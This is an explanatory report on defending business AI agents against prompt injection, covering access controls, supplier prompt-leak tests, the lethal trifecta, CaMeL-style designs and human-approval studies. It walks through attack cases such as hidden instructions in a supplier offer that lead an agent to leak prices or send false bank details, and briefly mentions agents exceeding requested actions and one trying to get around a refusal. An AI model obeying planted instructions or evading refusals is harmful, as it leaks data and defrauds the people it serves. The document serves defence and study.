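A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, and AI software is now widespread. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that 90 per cent of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software and 81 per cent use managed AI services.

The inventory should include AI gateways, programs that hold a company's keys to several model providers and pass requests on to them. Microsoft (2026) described three compromises of AI systems in August, one involving a gateway called LiteLLM. The attackers collected secrets from the running gateway, copied data from its database and installed mining software. Microsoft thinks they probably got in through flaws in the gateway, which was reachable from the internet. It advises companies to list which of their AI systems' management pages outsiders can reach and to restrict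 administrators' access. The attackers apparently didn't need a prompt attack, and an ordinary inventory could have drawn attention to the exposed gateway.

For prompt attacks, the inventory needs more detail. Each entry should list what the agent reads, who can write that material, what actions the agent can take and where it can send data. An entry for Cline's agent would have listed text from any GitHub user as an input and running commands as an action, which would have shown the danger before anyone exploited it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend a register of approved agents. The company should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed.

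Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs for its work. It still works well for AI agents because even a persuasive prompt can't make an agent do something it lacks the access to do. The agencies give two examples of excessive access: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

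The principle is old, but agents make it easier to break. An agent working through an employee's account can usually reach everything the employee can, as in the GitHub demonstration. Other systems may also come to rely on an agent whose access nobody has reviewed since launch. The agencies recommend checking authorisation for every request, and their patching example shows why the check should include who is asking. The agent needed broad access to install updates, but the insider who asked it to delete logs had no right to have them deleted.

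Least privilege limits what an AI system can access, and software enforces that limit whatever the model does. This is a better argument for it than a widely quoted statistic about breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13 per cent of organisations reported AI-related breaches, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper AI access controls. These figures don't show how much the controls reduce the risk, because they don't include the percentage of organisations with no breach that also lacked them.

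### Credentials for agents

An agent needs credentials, such as keys or tokens, to use other software. The easy way to supply them is to copy an employee's key or let several agents share a permanent one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they want the system to issue a credential only when the agent needs it. Separate credentials let the company shut off one agent without stopping the others and make it easier to see which agent did what.

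Expiring credentials help most against an attacker who steals one and saves it for later. If Cline's npm token had expired after each release, the failure to revoke it would probably have mattered much less.

Short-lived keys are less effective against a fast thief. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) described six machines that stole 53 bait keys for Amazon's cloud from decoy servers over six days and tried to use each key within ten seconds of stealing it. A key that lasts an hour would still have worked, so short-lived keys also need narrow permissions.

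A company can also limit where a key can be used and how many requests it allows. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a case Cloudflare investigated in which attackers obtained a token that had neither limit. They made about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, although Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

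Credentials are safest outside the model's context, where the software that carries out the tool calls can hold them, because a prompt attack can't make a model reveal a key it never received. Willison endorses similar advice to keep cloud credentials, server login keys and users' home folders out of reach of coding agents that run unattended.

Even perfect handling of credentials leaves the confused deputy problem, since the attacker doesn't need to steal a key.

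### Limits on outbound traffic

Companies have long used firewalls to control which outside addresses their systems can contact, and this works for agents too. In EchoLeak and GeminiJack, the data went to a server the attacker controlled. A list of approved destinations can block requests to unknown servers, however the prompt is worded. If a supplier hosts the assistant, the customer may have to ask the supplier what limits apply.

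Data can also leak through an approved destination. The agent in the GitHub demonstration needed access to GitHub to do its work, and a mailbox agent needs access to the company's mail server. The rules should therefore cover every place the agent can put text where outsiders can read it, including public web pages, shared documents and email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for outbound transfers where an error would have serious consequences, and data loss prevention tools tuned to agent behavior. Restricting which capabilities an agent can combine goes further, but that is a system design decision.

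Companies should also test these limits, including those a supplier has built in. Willison had been impressed by the protection against data theft in the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages. In 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in that protection.

### Supplier checks and the Dragos test

Checking suppliers matters more with AI because a prompt can contain anything the agent has read, and it may pass through several companies. For example, an AI router gives customers one connection to many models and forwards each request to a company that hosts the chosen model. Some routers also use marketplaces where resellers compete on price.

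Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested what happened to prompts on such routes. A team led by HD Moore, its chief research officer, sent nearly two million prompts containing bait. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each contained a web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account, all unique to that prompt. If anyone used one, the team could tell which prompt had leaked and which route it had taken. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that the prompts went through OpenRouter, a large AI router.

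Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes three main findings:

1. Outsiders obtained prompts from at least three hosting providers and tried to use the bait. In the worst case they stole a couple of hundred cloud keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.
2. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features, without breaking into anything.
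3. Some providers appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings or their own published policies. Some prompts sent to providers in the US went on to Chinese AI organisations, and one bait link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

The affected providers had not noticed the breaches until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO. The researchers also mapped about 2,000 routes and found hundreds that included a system they could not identify. A customer who reviewed only the company named on the invoice would have missed those systems.

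Third, zero data retention gives only limited protection. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this setting as a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The promise covers OpenAI's own service but does not bind a router or reseller elsewhere in the chain, and it cannot stop an intruder from copying a prompt while a server is processing it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that in the Dragos test, someone or something opened bait links days after the team had sent them with the setting switched on.

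OpenRouter said nobody had breached its systems. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, it dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 connections until they passed checks, in some cases as a precaution. ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name the dropped providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them.

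All three companies published explanations, which ENTER.CO summarises. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts. Phala reported an attack on one of its servers. A routing error at Novita sent some requests to another company's service for more than five months. A standard supplier questionnaire might have covered the first two kinds of failure, but probably not the third.

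Techno-Science points out that the test does not show that all AI providers leak prompts. Prompts sent through a router also reveal little about the risk of buying directly from a large model provider. A couple of hundred keys were stolen among nearly two million prompts, or about one in 10,000, but that is not a reliable leak rate because an intruder who copied a prompt without using the bait would leave no trace. The use of a key is stronger evidence of theft than the opening of a link, because an automated scanner might open a link that nobody stole. Dragos believes that attackers also copied real customers' prompts. That seems likely because the same servers were processing those prompts and the test prompts, but the bait could not prove it.

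The leaks were not prompt attacks, since nobody had to fool a model. But a dishonest router can achieve the same result as a prompt attack by changing a tool call on its way back to the customer. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* summarises a separate study in which nine of 428 routers inserted malicious code into tool calls. These were one of the 28 paid services and eight of the 400 free ones. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* warns that a router can behave normally in a short test and change tool calls in longer sessions, so passing one test before purchase is weak evidence of safety.

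Contracts can leave much of this work to the customer. OpenRouter's enterprise terms make the customer responsible for reviewing each model provider's data practices. The UK defence think tank RUSI notes that buyers may lack the bargaining power or technical visibility to check companies further up the chain. A small business can still choose its own hosting provider instead of accepting a router's default, or buy directly from a model provider for sensitive work. It can also put its own bait credentials in test prompts. Filters that remove keys before a prompt leaves the company help, although they will not catch a confidential contract.

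### Threat modelling

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, how they could reach it and what they could gain. Teams usually draw a line between the outside world and the company's own systems, and worry most about data that crosses it. That line is less useful for a language model, because the company's own database may contain text that an outsider wrote.

The customer-support agent in the joint guidance reads tickets, which customers write. It may also read account records, which look internal even though customers typed some of the fields, such as a name or a delivery note. It also receives text from another company's scheduling tool. The threat model should treat all of this as possible attacker input and list, for each source, the worst action the agent could take if it obeyed that input. The Alibaba Cloud case suggests including error messages from reputable suppliers.

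The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They recommend describing all tools in a plain, standard format.

The agencies point to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for lists of known threats. They caution that these lists focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. They also suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding harm caused by interactions between components as well as by a faulty component. It would suit cases like the GitHub demonstration, where the software worked as designed. A list of inputs and worst outcomes is probably enough for a chatbot that only reads public product pages.

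### Change control

Change control requires someone to review, test and record a change before it goes live. For ordinary software, these are mostly changes to code and settings. With an AI system, a new model or a few reworded sentences in the system prompt can change how the system responds to an attack, even if the company has altered nothing else.

The process should therefore cover the model version, the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the agent's permissions and the document collections it searches. Even a change that looks minor can be important. For example, letting an internal assistant search the shared support mailbox may need no new code, but it lets anyone who emails it put text into the assistant's context. In the Amazon Q case, an unreviewed prompt went out in an official release, which shows that prompts need the same review as code.

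Testing also has to change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently on the same prompt because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context varies. One successful run therefore proves little. A team can run the same tests many times on the old and new versions and compare how often each fails. The agencies warn that current tests are sensitive to small differences in wording and only partly cover real conditions, so a good score does not prove that a system is secure.

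They recommend introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and independence only as the results justify it, and keeping earlier versions so the company can go back to them. Going back may be difficult when a supplier updates a hosted model on its own schedule. Before buying, a company should ask whether it can stay on a fixed version, how much notice it will get of a change, and how long the old version will remain available.

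### Staff training

Phishing training teaches people to be careful about what they open and click. It is still worthwhile, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak or GeminiJack, because neither required an employee to make a mistake.

Training about prompt attacks should focus on the decisions people control. Employees who connect an agent to a mailbox or shared drive need to know that this also gives access to anyone who can influence the agent. Those who approve an agent's actions need to know what a suspicious request looks like, and that choosing "always allow" lets later actions through without review. Everyone should know not to paste passwords or keys into prompts, and where to report an assistant that does something nobody asked for.

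The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building "AI literacy" but say little else about training and offer no evidence of how much it helps. Training should not be the main defence for an agent with sensitive access.

### Blocklists and one-prompt patches

A blocklist rejects text that contains phrases from known attacks. This works badly for language because an attacker can reword a request, translate it or put it in an image, and the model may still follow it. The list also rejects innocent text, such as an article about prompt injection. Blocklists do stop some attacks copied without rewording, and one that included Khan's tests might have caught the issue title used against Cline.

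Hollister (2026), an engineer at Darktrace, describes mathematical research by NIST which found that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Darktrace sells security products, so it has an interest in showing the limits of fixed rules. The result also does not show how hard it is to find a prompt that gets through, and the cost of an attack depends on that difficulty. But it does mean that adding to a blocklist will never make it complete.

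The joint guidance recommends "deny lists" as one of several layers of control. A list can be much stronger when it names actions instead of phrases. If the software refuses every request to delete a backup, an attacker can't get around the rule by rewording the prompt. The rule still has to cover every tool that could delete the backup.

Patching works as before for the ordinary software around a model. The flaws listed in Amazon's account of the gateway attacks include one in Langflow, an AI development tool, that affects only versions before 1.3.0. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws in May 2025, as the Columbus Post notes, so companies had more than a year to update before the attacks Amazon observed in late 2026.

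If a supplier trains the model to refuse a reported prompt, or adds the prompt to a filter, the next attacker can try other wording. The security team should instead find out what the prompt made the system do and restrict the access that allowed it. Cline did this when it removed its issue-reading agents.

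## How can an AI system be built so that a successful attack does little harm?

A company can assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and build the rest of the system so that the attacker gains little by doing so. It can do this mainly by avoiding dangerous combinations of access, keeping outsiders' text away from the model that chooses the actions, and having ordinary software or a person check important actions. All of these make the system less convenient, and the strictest designs also limit it to fewer tasks.

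An invented procurement agent, similar to one that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, can show what each control does. The agent reads the offers that suppliers email in, searches the company's contract archive and sends email. An employee asks it to compare this week's offers for office chairs with the current contract and to email the comparison to the head of purchasing. One supplier has hidden instructions in its offer. A model that follows them could do three kinds of damage:

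- **Theft:** the agent searches the archive for competitors' prices and emails them to the hostile supplier.
- **Payment fraud:** the agent tells the accounts department, from the company's own mail system, that a supplier's bank details have changed.
- **A rigged comparison:** the agent reports the hostile offer as the best one.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the data out.

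The procurement agent has all three, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. The agent has to read untrusted content because its job is to read offers. Disconnecting the archive would not remove all the confidential data, because the week's other offers are also confidential and are in the same context as the hostile one. It is usually easier to stop the agent from sending data out. The company can limit it to internal email addresses and stop it from loading external web pages or images, which blocks the kind of route EchoLeak used. According to Willison, suppliers have usually fixed reported cases by blocking the route for sending data out.

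The hostile supplier then can't receive competitors' prices. However, the trifecta describes only data theft. The other two kinds of damage need no outside connection, because the false message to the accounts department and the rigged comparison both stay inside the company.

Willison also warns that suppliers can't protect customers who connect tools from several sources. A purchasing team might start with an agent that only reads offers, later give it access to the archive and then to email, and end up with all three capabilities without anyone deciding to combine them. Someone therefore has to check the whole combination whenever the team adds a tool.

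### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends the trifecta to harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

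"Changing state" means altering something, for instance by deleting a file or placing an order. A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs oversight from a person or another reliable check.

The company could apply the rule to the procurement agent in three ways. It could let the agent read offers only from suppliers the company trusts, but this shuts out new bidders and still fails if someone breaks into a trusted supplier's mailbox. It could remove the agent's access to the archive and all other confidential material, but then the agent could not make the comparison. Or it could let the agent read everything but restrict what it sends, which is the only option that gives the employee the comparison they asked for.

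In Meta's example of an email assistant, the agent may send a new message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. If the company counts its accounts department as a trusted recipient, this restriction stops the theft but not the payment fraud. To prevent the fraud, a person would have to check internal messages too, or the software would have to limit the agent to the one recipient the employee named.

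An agent's configuration can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The procurement agent could look up chair specifications online and then work on the archive with its connections closed. Any hostile instructions it picked up online would still be in its context, so the connections must stay closed until the session ends.

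In *New prompt injection papers*, a post from November 2025, Willison objected that Meta's original diagram of the rule labelled the combination of untrusted inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". He pointed out that an agent with that combination can do harm even if it has no private data. A procurement agent with no archive could still accept a terrible offer or tell every other bidder that the company had cancelled the purchase. Meta's team accepted the criticism and changed the diagram, explaining that the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst outcomes.

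Meta also excludes less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in the agent's answer. The rigged comparison is one example, but it could cost a company about to sign a large contract more than leaked prices would.

### Dropping privileges to the author's level

David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. He calls this rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, "attractively simple".

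A supplier can send the company an offer and perhaps look up its own contracts. The agent should therefore be able to do only those things while it has that supplier's offer in its context. If the hostile offer makes it search the archive, it finds only contracts the supplier already has. It can't write to the accounts department as a colleague, because the supplier couldn't. These limits don't prevent the supplier from making false claims about its chairs.

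The joint guidance describes an insider who got a patching agent to delete firewall logs. The same rule would have stopped this, because the agent would have had only the insider's own permissions for that request.

Comparing offers is harder because the context contains text from several suppliers. Strictly, the agent should have only the permissions that all of them share, which may be almost none. The developer can get around this by having the agent read each offer in a separate session and pass a few facts to a new session that has access to the archive. These must be facts that can't carry instructions, such as a price or a delivery date, because a paragraph summarising the offer could repeat hostile text from it.

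The rule also depends on knowing who wrote each passage. An email from a colleague may contain a forwarded message from a supplier, and the contract archive holds many documents that suppliers drafted. If the software can't determine who wrote a passage, it should treat the passage as an outsider's.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, separates planning from reading and uses ordinary code for enforcement. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

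The design uses two language models and an interpreter, which is conventional software that carries out a program line by line. Based on the description by the technology site TechSpot, the procurement task would run like this:

1. The planning model, which the designers call "privileged", receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It never sees an offer. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: fetch the offers, extract the price and delivery date from each, find the current contract, build a table and email it to the head of purchasing.
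2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the offers and stores them under a name such as "offers". The planning model can use that name in its program but cannot read what is stored there.
3. When the program needs a price, the interpreter gives the offer to the second model, which the designers call "quarantined". This model reads the untrusted text and returns the price. A hostile offer can fool it, but it has no tools and so can't take any action.
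4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from. When the program combines data, the record covers all the sources, so the software knows that the finished table contains both supplier text and archive material.
5. Before a sensitive action, the interpreter checks the data against security rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might be that archive material may go only to employees. The interpreter can then carry out the action, block it or ask the user.

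The theft fails because the planning model finished the program before either model read the hostile offer. The program has no step that sends archive material to a supplier or emails the accounts department, and the offer can't add one.

The hostile offer can still corrupt the data inside the planned steps. The quarantined model might return a false price, which would rig the comparison. If the employee had asked for a written summary, the hostile text might get a sentence about new bank details into an email that the head of purchasing trusts. Payment fraud would be possible again, despite the fixed program. A table that accepts only numbers and dates keeps such a sentence out.

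A request to reply to every supplier would be harder to handle, because the recipients' addresses would come from the offers. The interpreter would detect that untrusted text had determined an email's destination, and a sensible rule would require the employee's approval before the email was sent.

### What CaMeL costs

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. The tests used 15 openly available models, most of them small. When there was no attack, the agents solved an average of 59.4 per cent of the tasks with no defence and 24.9 per cent with CaMeL.

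In 13,935 attacked runs, 20 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 2,322 against the undefended agents. One small model accounted for 17 of the 20.

Most of the lost usefulness seems to come from the planning step, since a model that can't write a working program can't do the task. One model failed to produce a program that would execute in 68 per cent of runs. CaMeL's designers developed and tested it mainly with large commercial models, so a business using one should expect a smaller loss, although these figures don't show how much smaller. Xu and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with a design of their own.

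Chang and colleagues found a similar trade-off on test cases they generated themselves. Attacks succeeded in 17.5 per cent of cases without a defence and in 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks.

CaMeL also costs more to run. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it used about 94,000 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. Model providers generally charge by the token, so the same model would cost roughly three times as much. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, CaMeL cost $5.40 for 17 tasks with up to five attempts at each, or about 32 cents per task. That excludes the cost of a model the researchers ran on their own machines. Additional checks raised the total to as much as $18.37. For a company comparing offers worth thousands of pounds, failed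 tasks would be a much bigger problem than these fees.

Setting up CaMeL also takes some work. The planning model writes its program before any tool has returned a result, so a company must give it the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, describes documenting these formats as a modest job, done once for each set of tools.

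Xu and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, CapLite. Its planning model produces a fixed list of actions before reading any outside text, and ordinary code then checks each one. The code allows an email or payment only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or destination, or the user confirms it. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 runs, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. However, it solved only 28.1 per cent of the tasks, a weakness much like CaMeL's. The code also does not check the wording of a message, which a hostile offer could still influence.

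The same tests show the danger of letting an agent's model write its own security rules. Three other defences did this in different ways, and between 214 and 676 attacks got through each of them. One, Progent, has the model write a policy on which actions to allow and update it as the task proceeds. Within one family of models, attacks on Progent succeeded more often as the models got larger, from 3.0 per cent with the smallest to 14.2 per cent with the largest. A more capable model will therefore not necessarily write safer rules for itself.

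There is little public evidence of businesses using CaMeL or similar designs. Even sandboxing, a simpler form of isolation that limits the files and connections an agent can reach, is off by default in some popular agent products, according to the security company Sophos. One of these is OpenClaw, the program that the Cline attacker installed on developers' machines. A buyer should ask whether isolation is on by default and who can turn it off.

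### Six patterns and what each gives up

Many business tasks don't need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so all six designs restrict what the agent can do. The table applies them to the procurement agent.

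| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile offer can still do | What the business gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which never reads the offer | Any task that requires the agent to read offers |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned email or search, and the recipient if the plan leaves it open | The ability to change the plan after reading an offer |
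| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each offer and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | Give a false answer about itself | Tasks that depend on free text or on reading offers together |
| Dual LLM | A planning model with tools handles outside text only by name, and a quarantined model reads it | Corrupt the text the quarantined model returns, including a draft email | A planning model that can react to what the offers contain |
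| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | The planning model writes a complete program, and software runs it | Corrupt the content of a planned email | Tasks for which the model can't write a working program |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's words from the context before the model writes its answer | Much the same as before, since this pattern protects against hostile users | Answers that take account of the user's exact wording |

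Map-reduce suits the chair comparison. One model reads each offer and extracts the price, delivery date and length of warranty. Ordinary software rejects anything that isn't a number or a date and puts the values in a table. A different part of the system, which never sees the offers, looks up the current contract and sends the table to the head of purchasing.

The hostile supplier can still get a false price into the table, but it could also do that with an honest-looking offer. The company handles false prices as it always has, by holding the supplier to the written terms before it signs. The hostile text can't change the other suppliers' figures, because the model that reads it is given no other offer.

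The drawback of this design is that the table leaves out everything that doesn't fit its fields. If a supplier reserves the right to raise prices after six months, the table won't show it. A person still has to read the small print of the best offers, so the agent saves less time than the company may have hoped.

Some tasks need free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant that replies to an outsider using information from the user's recent messages. A fixed plan stops the outsider's message from adding or reordering steps, but the message could still influence who receives the reply and what it contains. For example, it could make the assistant find more confidential information and hide it in the reply in invisible characters. Software can strip these characters, but deciding whether the visible text reveals too much is harder to automate, and companies usually leave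 that to a person.

### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easy they are to reverse. For example, deleting important records needs approval, and so does any request to delete logs.

The procurement agent can search the archive without approval, provided its other controls prevent the results from leaving. Accepting an offer, changing a supplier's bank details and sending any email, internal or external, should require approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use internal email to ask a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert, which is how the payment fraud in the chair example works.

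#### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and sends the results to an external auditor. The user has told it to send only summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

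The approver sees an approved recipient, a permitted tool and an ordinary file name. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains exactly what the user wanted to withhold. To notice this, the approver would have to know how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues derive four requirements for the approval screen:

- It shows the user's original instructions word for word.
- It shows the exact action, file and recipient as recorded by separate software, not as the agent describes them. If any of these change after approval, the software checks again.
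- It states the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps in one place, such as "this attachment contains raw invoice data".
- It links that statement to the evidence, and shows where evidence is missing.

They tested these ideas with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
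|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. It is less certain that stating the consequence works better than showing a full log. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence had an advantage of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

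Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Staff might do worse at work, where almost every request is legitimate and they have little reason to expect an attack. But a procurement manager, who knows the company's suppliers, might do better than the volunteers.

#### Approving by habit

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3 per cent of the unrequested ones. Nearly nine in ten let the agent make a seemingly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third also let it read private messages.

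Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions they had not requested. The standing rules blocked a smaller share of these actions than asking every time, by about 20 percentage points. A company can avoid part of this problem by setting some rules to "never" itself. The procurement agent, for instance, has no reason to send anyone new bank details.

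In Yan's study, the agent went beyond its task without any attacker. Some people may have approved the extra actions because they found them useful, rather than out of habit. The session took about 11 minutes on average, too short to show what happens after months of approving similar requests.

Other evidence suggests that people do get tired of approving requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, often because users had switched off prompts that would have interrupted them hundreds of times in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run the file setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. These are counts of reported problems, so they can't show what share of all users approve without looking.

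*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software practitioners who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may be acting out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. An agent may also try to get around a refusal, as one interviewee saw after refusing several requests. If a manager refuses to let the procurement agent email a contract to a supplier, the software should also stop it from sharing the same contract through a link.

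Suppliers are responding by asking people for permission less often. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent Claude Code for several types of subscription. In this mode, an automated check decides many of the permission requests that the user would otherwise have to answer. Fewer interruptions may help people take the remaining requests seriously, but a company that relied on these requests as a control needs to know that the default has changed.

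Software that blocks actions outright may protect better than software that asks a person to approve them. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that tracks how an agent made each file, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 actions that would have broken the user's instructions. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent, which completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Their trial with volunteers used a different set-up, so the two results are not directly comparable.

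Software can block the procurement agent from sending archive material to any supplier, whatever the offer contains and however busy the manager is. The manager then has to approve only a few decisions, such as accepting an offer, and has time to read the contract first.

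## How much protection do filters and model training give?

Filters and model training make a prompt attack much less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out. Against the most resistant models, a single attempt with a known attack now works less than 1 per cent of the time. The rate climbs when the attacker can keep trying, or asks for something close to what the user wanted. A company should therefore use these defences and also limit what an agent can do.

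### How the three defences work

When the procurement agent reads the hostile supplier's offer, data marking, instruction training and guardrails could each stop the hidden instructions from taking effect.

Data marking changes the offer's text before it reaches the model, so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three ways to do this, which it calls spotlighting. The software can put a boundary marker before and after the text, insert an unusual character between all the words, or convert the text into an encoding that the model can read, such as Base64. In the system prompt, the developer explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. An attacker who guesses the boundary marker can fake the end of the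 untrusted section. This is harder when the mark runs through the whole text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a guardrail called Prompt Shields.

Instruction training teaches the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from anyone else has no authority to override either. During training, the model works on tasks that contain planted instructions and earns a reward for completing the task without obeying them. This takes a huge number of attacks, more than people can write. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that supplies them:

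1. GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, gets control of one item in a simulated task, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
2. It plants a prompt, observes how the defending model responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defending model earns one if it resists and still completes the user's task.
4. As the defending models improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.
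5. OpenAI then uses the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training the models it releases.

Guardrails check what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. An input guardrail might flag the hidden lines in the offer before the agent acts on them. An output guardrail might block an email that sends competitors' prices to a supplier. Anthropic uses both in some products. Its "probes" inspect tool results for planted instructions, and its auto mode adds a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous.

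A guardrail is often a trained model too. It estimates how suspicious something looks, so it can miss an attack, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak, or flag a harmless offer.

### What each defence achieves

In Microsoft's own experiments in 2024, spotlighting cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT models of the time and measured individual attacks, so the figures don't show what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the attacks have changed.

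Academic tests of defences have often been too easy. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to find effective prompts, while most defences had been tested only against handwritten ones. They tested eight defences and found that filters that work on the text were fast but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that published defences did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

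Training has greatly improved protection. An early version of GPT-Red found a kind of direct attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says it works less than 10 per cent of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct attacks, 0.05 per cent of attempts succeeded against Sol.

Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files were harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed in 3.77 per cent of these attempts, again in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its next flagship model, gives a rate of 0.21 per cent for Astra.

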